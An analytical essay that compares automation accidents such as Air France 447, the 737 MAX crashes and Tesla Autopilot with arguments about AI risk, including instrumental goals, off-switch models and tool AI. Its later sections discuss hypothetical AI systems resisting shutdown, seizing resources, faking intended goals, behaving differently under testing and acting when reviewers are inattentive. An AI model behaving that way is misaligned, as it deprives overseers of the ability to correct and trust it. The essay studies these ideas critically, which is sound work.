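Nearly everything Bainbridge described happened within four and a half minutes on Air France flight 447. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, gives the details in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). An Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. At 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers switched from their normal mode to one without protection against a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

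The aircraft was still flying properly, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed as it rose. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea with its nose still raised, killing everyone on board.

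The investigators had to infer what the pilots believed. The copilot at the controls may have feared he was flying too fast, since he remarked on the speed and pulled the throttles back to idle. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall, without realising the protection had gone. He was also influenced by the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the autopilot disconnected and later returned in a different mode, directing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the change. BEA thought the copilot probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at cruising height.

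Human factors researchers use *mode confusion* to mean losing track of what an automatic system is currently set to do, and *automation bias* to mean the tendency to accept the system's output without checking it enough. On flight 447 the two probably reinforced each other, because the bars would have looked most trustworthy to a pilot who thought the old mode was still active.

The design of the stall warning made matters worse. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it could stop while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

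It would be unfair to blame only the two pilots. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had practiced stalls in the simulator only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what was coming. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that probes could ice up, and Air France had begun fitting its aircraft with a newer model two days before the crash. They had paid far less attention to how often crews failed to use the procedure meant to make the icing harmless.

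### The 737 MAX and Perrow's normal accidents

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with automation that intervened while the pilots were flying by hand. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The software read only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

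On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 final report, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who lost control. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, but switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely.

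After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines of that procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX followed it, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

Automation bias is a poor explanation here, since the pilots tried to counteract the automated system from the start. Boeing had wrongly assumed that a crew would recognise the movement as a familiar fault and correct it within seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The Lion Air captain had to diagnose the problem while the control column shook and warnings indicated that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

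The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general account of such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He was interested in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to stop the sequence. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine, however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds connections.

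Flight 447 fits Perrow's description of a normal accident well. Ice in a tube removed the stall protection, disconnected the autopilot and later silenced a warning, and the pilots had only minutes to work out how these failures were connected. The MAX is a weaker example, because an engineer studying the design can see that a single sensor can push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's repair was also fairly simple. The revised software compares both sensors and intervenes only once for each event. If every accident involving automation counted as normal in Perrow's sense, nobody would have reason to look for such faults.

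Even where Perrow's theory fits, it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. Researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers described organisations that had run complex, tightly coupled operations for years with few serious accidents, through constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow could answer that these organisations would eventually have a serious accident, but that claim is hard to refute and gives little help to anyone deciding whether to build a system. Complexity and tight coupling are still worth looking for in AI systems. An agent with access to a company's email, code and bank account connects things that used to be separate, and it can act on all of them before anyone has reviewed what it is doing.

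### Tesla's Autopilot and what its name suggests

Tesla's Autopilot steered a car within its lane and held a set speed or a distance from the car in front, while the driver was supposed to watch the road. On 7 May 2016 a driver in Florida was using it when a lorry turned across the highway. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the driver died. NTSB investigators found that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when they should have been there. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, which it was not designed to detect reliably.

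In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane towards a concrete barrier. With no car ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards its set speed, from 62 to about 71 miles per hour. The driver did not react before the impact, which killed him. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, although he had told his family that the car had veered towards the same spot before. The Board blamed both his reliance on Autopilot and Tesla's way of checking that drivers were attentive. The car sensed turning force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking at the road.

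When the US road safety regulator closed a long investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it listed at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. Lawsuits over other crashes don't always establish a cause. In August 2026, Tesla agreed to settle a claim that Autopilot and its marketing had contributed to a fatal crash in 2023 (Kang, 2026, *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

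Critics had long suspected that the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to stop watching the road. In a survey of 2,005 drivers published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave each driver two of five names of driver-assistance systems, without the brands or any description, and asked what would be safe while using them. For "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, against 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to take a nap, compared with 3 per cent for the other names.

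This is good evidence about first impressions, because the respondents had little besides the name to go on, but weaker evidence about owners, who also learn from using the car. When the Institute later surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, 42 per cent of those with Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 53 per cent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name, but it allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. People may learn to relax from how a system behaves as much as from its name. The defence that "Autopilot" is accurate in the aviation sense has some merit, since an aircraft autopilot also needs watching, but most car buyers have never had to watch one.

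An administrative law judge in California concluded that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, and the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted that finding on 16 December 2025, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling as describing Tesla's choice of names as part of "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension.

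By 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and so kept its licence (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". But Tesla disputed the state's finding in a suit filed on 13 February, claiming that the state had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*).

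AI companies have borrowed a different aviation term, "copilot". GitHub gave the name to its programming assistant in 2021, and Microsoft later used it for about a dozen products. Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence*, a blog post on metaphors for AI, argues that the word lets companies promise investors a machine that does real intellectual work while assuring users and regulators that a human remains in command. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Petersen and a colleague in which describing AI systems as agents led readers to hold the companies behind them less responsible for mistakes.

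### Overreliance and lost skill among users of AI

Researchers have now run experiments on people who use language models, so the case no longer depends on pilots and drivers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a direct test of automation bias, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included advice on checking its output, and they were free to ignore the suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the doctors given sound suggestions, so their training had not been enough to protect them.

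Other trials measured what people learn while they have help. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints written by teachers largely removed the harm. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did considerably better than those who let it write the code.

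These experiments concern people who never acquired a skill. Bainbridge also predicted that experts would lose theirs, but the evidence for that is weaker. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after doctors began to use AI that highlights possible growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. Still, the result fits Bainbridge's prediction, in doctors who had done the job well a few months earlier.

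All of these studies are short, and most of them used models that are now old. A better model makes fewer errors, but it also gives the user less practice at catching them, so the errors that remain may be more likely to go unnoticed.

### What the accidents are evidence of

The comparison between autopilots and AI is strong where it concerns how people behave, because the experiments with doctors and students are consistent with the accidents. It is weaker where the accidents depended on time pressure, since many AI agents can pause while people think, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, and it often is for an agent that edits documents.

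The accidents also don't show that automation is dangerous on balance, since they are a selection of failures. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) worry about automation bias among officers watching for a nuclear attack, but they also say in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They expect well-designed automation to reduce accidents even in nuclear forces. Human factors researchers can accept all this, since they criticize systems whose designers relied on a supervisor and then made the supervisor's job impossible.

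The accidents are not evidence that an AI system will pursue aims against its users. MCAS came closest to looking as if it did, because it pushed the nose down again each time the captain corrected it. But it was responding to a sensor that still gave a high reading, and it did not track the captain's efforts or try to overcome them. Horowitz and his co-authors class airline autopilots as rule-based systems, which do poorly in situations their rules don't cover. They treat the possibility that a system will learn something contrary to its designers' intent as a separate problem that belongs to machine learning.

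People who worry about misalignment can still use the human factors findings, because a supervisor who misses ordinary errors will probably miss misaligned behaviour too. Suppose an agent acts against its users' interests ten times in a year. If its reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of catching each act, the chance of missing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the reviewer has grown used to approving everything and has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each act, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The reviewer may also notice an act but dismiss it as another harmless glitch, as crews before flight 447 had dismissed real stall warnings as false.

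This reasoning implies that misalignment would do more harm if it exists, but not that it is more likely to exist, since an agent can be badly supervised without having any aims against its users. The calculation also assumes that the ten acts are independent and equally easy to spot, which is reasonable for accidental faults. A system that chose to act when its reviewer was least attentive, which no autopilot has ever been able to do, would escape notice more often than calculated.

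## The view that general systems with open-ended goals are different

Automation accidents give little reason to expect a machine to wait until its supervisor looks away to misbehave. People who expect this of some future AI systems rely on an argument about goals from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) claimed that unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

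Ordinary chess programs do nothing of the kind, and the argument doesn't imply that they should. It applies only to systems that meet certain conditions:

1. The system is competent across many domains, not only the one its task belongs to.
2. It selects actions for their results.
3. Its goal leaves the means and the resources unlimited.
4. Resources and continued operation help with most goals of that kind.
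5. So the system will tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, which may bring it into conflict with people.

### Why very different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The second premise comes from a definition. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built.

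Resources and continued operation are *instrumental goals*, things a system seeks because they help it reach other goals. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the argument for continued operation is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to his friends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) makes the same point about a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

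In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim more carefully. He argued that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for these tendencies because most people have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return but no drive to do it.

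He also added that the goal must extend some way into the future, or continued operation is useless. And because software can copy itself, he said, an agent might not care whether a particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goal carries on. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same aims.

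The conflict in the last step doesn't require hostility. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, before criticising the rest of the argument, Grace (2022) explains this part with the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they are rivals if each project might fail for lack of energy.

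Bostrom argued that a very intelligent system might not see that such behaviour was wrong, because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could have all of that even if its only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi. This possibility means that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but it doesn't show that AI developers are likely to produce a system with a dangerous goal.

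### Which premises cruise control fails

The first three premises don't hold for cruise control. It only regulates speed, it applies a formula instead of comparing the results of possible actions, and it can act only through the throttle.

The fourth premise is true of cruise control. A car whose engine is too weak for a hill would hold its speed better with a larger one. Cruise control also stops holding the speed when the driver brakes, so staying engaged would help too. But the controller has no representation of either fact, so neither can influence what it does, and it does not resist being switched off.

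An autopilot has more loops and more modes, but it fails in the same places. This weakens the reassuring version of the comparison considerably. If autopilots never resist their pilots, that is what Omohundro and Bostrom would predict, and so the record can't count against them. (Nor does it count in their favour, since everybody else predicts it as well.)

It is an open question whether anyone is building systems that do satisfy the premises. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by 25 researchers including Bengio and Hinton, reported that companies were turning to generalist systems that can act on their own and pursue goals, but described the autonomy of existing systems as limited. AI agents have since become ordinary commercial products, so the first two premises look much less hypothetical than they did in 2008, though people still dispute how far present agents fit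 the second.

### Three instructions

The third premise depends a good deal on the exact goal. If the goal is to hold 30 m/s, the best possible result is zero error, and 31 m/s is as bad as 29. On a flat road, applying more force than drag requires makes the result worse. Once the engine is strong enough for the hills on the route, a system with this goal has almost no use for anything else.

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine learning researcher Krakovna (2015) asks what would happen if a passenger told a self-driving car to "get me to the airport as fast as possible" and the car assigned no value to speed limits or to avoiding pedestrians. A 30 km journey takes 1,000 seconds at 30 m/s and 750 seconds at 40 m/s. A car scored only on travel time will choose the higher speed to save 250 seconds, because nothing in its score counts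 against doing so. Krakovna credits Russell with the general point that when a goal omits something people care about, a system that optimises for that goal is likely to push the omitted thing to an extreme.

The car could kill someone, but the journey takes fifteen minutes, which is too short for longer plans such as raising money for a faster car. Grace similarly observes that a player in a timed chess game would be foolish to use the time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

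The third instruction is "maximise deliveries this year". It also has a deadline, but a year is long enough for early investment to increase the total. A system with this goal could rent extra vans in January and use them until December. It could take over loading bays that other firms need, or split one order into five parcels. If managers suspended it for a week, it would lose about 2 per cent of the year's deliveries, so it has a reason to prevent them from suspending it. The goal also has no upper limit on deliveries. Most of these incentives fade by the last week of December, because extra vans could add few deliveries in the time left. The deadline therefore limits the problem, and a nearer deadline would limit it more.

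The argument concerns the goal a system actually pursues, which may or may not be the one its user had in mind. It is not a prediction of what a present language model would do if given these words. Such a model would very probably understand that the passenger wants to arrive without running anybody over.

### Why a bounded task may not remove the problem

Bostrom saw a difficulty with giving AI systems only tasks that have a definite end. Suppose an agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check, and then to check again.

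Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent's plan has a 0.99 probability of success. A further check would raise that probability by 0.005.

if the check costs nothing: 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995, which is more than 0.99

if the check carries a penalty of 0.01: 0.995 − 0.01 = 0.985, which is less than 0.99

A *maximiser*, a system that always takes the option with the highest expected value, makes the check in the first case and stops in the second. Suppose that every further check halves the remaining chance of failure. The second check then adds 0.0025 to the chance of success, the third adds 0.00125, and so on, never reaching certainty. If checks carry no penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, it stops after three, because the fourth would add only about 0.0006.

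Limiting a system's task does not by itself limit the effort the system puts into it. Designers who want a system to stop have to penalize further effort or restrict the actions it can take, as the makers of cruise control did.

A penalty applies only to costs that somebody thought to include. A designer might charge the agent for computing time and forget to charge it for other people's time. The size of the penalty matters too. A charge of 0.01 deters a step worth 0.005. But if a person were about to switch the agent off before it had made anything, its chance of success would fall from 0.99 to zero. A step that kept it running would then be worth 0.99, and a charge of 0.01 would not deter it. Designers could attach a huge penalty to interference with the switch, but they would then have to define interference. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would hold against a capable system, which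 would treat them as problems to work around. For instance, a system with a built-in aversion to changing its own code might build another program to run the changed version.

Russell would rather change the system's goal. In his design, the machine aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do. Russell (2019) models this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to let it go ahead. Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to its plan being worth 10 to the person, and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −10.

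act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

wait for the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

In this model, the robot does best to wait and leave the off-switch alone, because the person will stop the plan only if it is harmful. Russell presents this result as a theorem.

The theorem depends on the person having good judgement. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4. If the robot is already 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than one time in twenty. A bored reviewer who approves everything also gives the robot no reason to wait, since waiting then has the same result as acting. Russell's design does answer the coffee problem, but it makes the machine's deference depend on how uncertain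 the machine is and how reliable it estimates the supervisor to be.

Penalties and uncertainty both rely on designers being able to decide what the system treats as good or bad. That was a reasonable assumption about the hand-written programs of earlier decades.

### Written and trained systems

Ajeya Cotra rejects the comparison between AI and ordinary tools. In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, she and the host, Rob Wiblin, discussed how people picture AI. Wiblin guessed that people who aren't worried about it picture a can opener or a toaster. He then decided that this was unfair to them and that they picture a tool somebody designed, and Cotra suggested Google Maps.

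She said the two differ in how they are made. Engineers decided what Google Maps should be like and wrote code to match. Developers of advanced AI use what she called a "black box search procedure" to encourage creativity, agency and an understanding of the system's own situation. If Google Maps sends drivers down a closed road, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code or map entry and correct it. Developers can't correct a language model's bad directions that way, but they can train it on better examples and test it again.

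This point is independent of the argument from instrumental goals. Omohundro said he didn't care whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, so his argument would apply even to a maximiser whose code an engineer had written and understood in full. Cotra's point applies to a trained system even if its goals are modest, or if it has no stable goals. *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, a restatement from 2026, uses both arguments. It warns that companies are building systems that will outdo people at almost everything important, and that the companies can only grow and shape these systems and hope the shaping lasts.

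However, the two reasons aren't fully compatible. If nobody knows how a trained system reaches its decisions, nobody knows that it selects actions as a maximiser would. Cotra's point is a good reason to be careful with such a system, but it isn't evidence for the second premise.

Cotra thought it was worth trying to train AI systems to explain themselves. Go players now copy moves from programs without knowing why the moves are good. A developer could train a program to comment on its play, but she cautioned that people would reward comments that sounded convincing, even if they didn't give the real reasons for the moves. For an AI that runs a business, she suggested rewarding plans that people understand instead of the money it makes. People would need to review only a small fraction of the plans, perhaps one in 10,000, because a second model would learn their judgement and apply it to the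 rest. She worried that a company using this method would eventually lose to one that rewarded results, because it would have to give up good strategies that nobody could explain.

Training a system to learn a goal also has an advantage over writing the goal down, which the Google Maps comparison obscures. Grace points out that someone who tries to write down human values from memory may leave one out, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Programs trained on photographs almost never produce a face without a nose. The self-driving car that ignores pedestrians has a goal with a part missing, and this kind of mistake is much more likely when a person writes the goal than when a system learns it from many examples.

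Krakovna had already replied that a system could understand human values perfectly and not adopt them. People understand what evolution selected them for, but they still eat sugar. Matthew Barnett's doubts about comparisons with evolution apply to this one too, but the distinction between understanding values and adopting them doesn't depend on it. A fraudster can also understand what his victims want without sharing their aims. Grace accepts that a system might pretend to have the goal its trainers intended, in which case its real goal could be almost anything. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests of behaviour may not reveal this, because an advanced system might behave differently when it is being tested. The faces are good evidence that training can teach a system what people value, but much weaker evidence of what the system will then do.

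### What it means to have a goal

Grace mainly objects to the word "goal-directed". In one exact sense, a system is goal-directed if it always does whatever maximises a particular *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes, given what it believes. Many such functions would make it worthwhile to control almost everything, because almost everything can be of some use. But no real system, including a person, fully meets this definition, because none can perform the full calculation in a complicated world.

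She imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, followed by one with a better algorithm and one that also opens and closes the windows. The system at the far end renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at that temperature. Companies might want something much nearer the thermostat. A household robot, for example, could run on an enormous number of fixed responses, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. With enough of them, it would reliably tidy the house without ever looking for a strange new way to do it or thinking about its off-switch.

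Omohundro argued that a capable system wouldn't stay inconsistent, because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up petrol without being better off. He thought a system that could modify itself would remove such flaws and end up close to a perfect maximiser. Bostrom was not convinced, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. Grace adds that a system might repair one inconsistency and be left with another like it. A robot made of fixed responses won't begin to repair itself unless one of those responses leads it to.

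Customers will also pay for more goal-directed systems, because these leave them less to plan. Grace accepts this but thinks customers also have reasons to prefer less goal-directed ones. Employers, for example, often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If extreme maximisers are as dangerous as claimed, milder versions should cause trouble for their owners, who would then have a reason to buy something else.

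This is a strong objection to inferring "the system will try to control everything" directly from "the system has a goal". It makes the second premise a matter of degree, which researchers have proposed ways to measure. But it doesn't refute the argument, because a system needn't be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. Grace herself says that people are close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

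Her next objection is that taking over the universe may not be worth the effort and resources. Ruling the universe would probably help a little with her own goal of finding good romance, but taking it over would be so difficult and require so many resources that she finds the idea laughable. The same is true of nearly every human goal. A takeover may be easier for an advanced AI, but somebody has to show that it is easy enough to be worthwhile. Bostrom had similarly conceded that agents may not find it worthwhile if they have no easy way to acquire resources or face equally powerful competitors. This objection weakens the prediction of world conquest more than the prediction of conflict, because borrowing a neighbouring department's servers or delaying a shutdown for a few days takes very little effort.

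### Whether the argument would prove too much about companies

Grace then applies the argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. They also seek money and influence, which help with nearly any goal. If the argument were sound, corporations should have taken control of the future long ago and left people with nothing. They do cause serious problems, but few people consider them a threat to human existence.

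Cotra had partly accepted this comparison in the interview. She said that corporations, although made up of people, often pursue something other than an average of what those people want, and she had some sympathy with those who think the economy is already out of control. The economy frightened her less than AI because people understand it better and it has so far moved at a human pace.

Grace anticipates replies of this sort, such as that companies may be safe because they consist of people, who can rein them in, or because they aren't clever enough or consistent enough in what they pursue. She answers that if so, the original argument needs a premise about these things, and it has none. She is right, and the argument should be repaired by adding a premise that the people in and around the system can't restrain it.

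The repaired argument is better, but its conclusion no longer follows from the nature of goals alone. It also depends on what checks constrain the system. Suppose a delivery firm staffed by people is told to maximise deliveries. Some drivers will refuse to speed, an accountant may report the split parcels, and a manager who sabotaged a competitor could go to prison. If AI agents took over all of these jobs, the firm would lose those checks unless somebody built replacements. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about whether anyone would build them and whether they would work.

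Grace ended her list by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Whether the premise can be tested

*But AI is Different*, a short 2026 essay that a blogger posted on behalf of a friend, makes the more general complaint that people who warn of AI risk have the same answer to every precedent. If a critic says that societies have controlled unwilling people for thousands of years, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any of those people. They answer the objection that humans and chimpanzees are not strict optimisers by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find something to optimise.

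The essay treats this view as a philosophical premise that its holders have shielded from evidence. They place superintelligence outside every class of comparable cases, assume that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle, and describe the future system so loosely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way they need. No observation could then change anyone's mind, which the essay gives as the reason well-informed people assign probabilities of catastrophe as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5. It adds that scholars with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery, so people relying on reasoning alone to predict the behavior of a machine that doesn't exist should expect to do worse.

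*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* raises a similar objection to a book by the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It says the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already admitted part of this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which tries to put the argument from instrumental goals in mathematical form. They described earlier versions of the argument as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical".

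One comment on the essay, from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, argues that if nobody can be confident that the old comparisons don't apply to AI, nobody can be confident that they do, and that with stakes this uneven the sensible response is caution. The point about confidence seems right. The argument for caution is too broad, because uncertainty and high stakes would justify caution about any catastrophe someone could describe, and people can't prepare for all of them. Another commenter would use the history of technology to predict how fast companies will adopt AI, but not whether it will replace human mental work altogether. Electricity and television didn't replace it, but they never had a clear way to do so, whereas AI does.

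The essay's complaint applies to anyone who answers each objection by imagining a cleverer machine, but it applies less to the five premises, which specify in advance which features matter. An engineer can show that cruise control lacks those features without taking any view on superintelligence, and researchers can look for them in AI systems. If increasingly capable agents with long tasks and real opportunities to do otherwise kept accepting shutdown and leaving spare resources alone, that would be evidence against the argument, just as resistance would be evidence for it. Results from weaker systems can't settle what much stronger ones will do, particularly if the stronger ones can recognise a test. But the complaint applies most strongly to a proponent who says that no result at any level of ability would count as evidence.

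## The proposal to build advanced AI as a tool

The argument from instrumental goals applies to systems that act on what they calculate. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that Omohundro had assumed this in his definition of AI, and asked why advanced AI should work that way. He proposed *tool AI* as an alternative, a general system that works out what to do and tells a person instead of doing it.

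### Karnofsky's argument from Google Maps

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Nothing would lead the program to trick the driver, because it doesn't maximise anything that depends on the driver's choice.

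Karnofsky expressed the difference as two short sets of instructions:

tool: calculate which action would maximise P, given the data D; then display that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives

agent: calculate which action would maximise P, given the data D; then carry it out

Suppose a company wants cheaper web servers, so P is the monthly saving. The tool lists possible changes, including stopping six idle machines and cancelling the backups, and an engineer rejects cancelling the backups, whereas the agent cancels them itself. Both programs do the same calculation and differ only in whether they display the result or act on it. Karnofsky argued that programmers who can separate calculating from acting can always choose to have the program display its results, and that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's quiz program Watson, for example, answered aloud on television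 but could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

He distinguished such a tool, which would have no goals of its own, from an *oracle*, which in most discussions meant an AI that has its own goals but is confined to answering questions. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, partly because software already worked that way and partly because he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking one. Researchers could examine a tool's predictions openly, and even use the tool to study how to make agents safe.

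Some people expected AI to become powerful by rewriting its own code, and to turn into an agent in the process. Karnofsky replied that engineers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others pointed out that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky's tool would work with the data it was given, perhaps with a few harmless ways of getting more, and would recommend any further collection to its users. The users could drop particular checks once experience showed they were unnecessary.

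Some people also told him that others would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This answer works as a criticism of the Singularity Institute's research but is a poor defence of tool AI, because an ordinary company might build an agent just to save its staff some work.

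Under Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, cruise control counts as an agent because it applies the throttle setting it has calculated, while the flight director that probably misled the copilot of Air France 447 counts as a tool because it only gave advice.

### Why Yudkowsky thought the calculation was the hard part

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, accepted that a planner that only reports its plans might be the best design, but denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. Karnofsky had sketched it as a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the action that scores best. Yudkowsky counted four parts whose workings nobody had specified: understanding the user, modelling the world, finding good plans and explaining them. He thought most of the difficulty lay in the first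 three, which an agent also needs.

No program can examine every possible action. Google Maps doesn't even examine every route. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner for harder problems has to take shortcuts, so the plan it reports depends partly on which plans its shortcuts make easy to find. To beat people at such problems, it would also have to discover new methods and write new software, as those researchers did.

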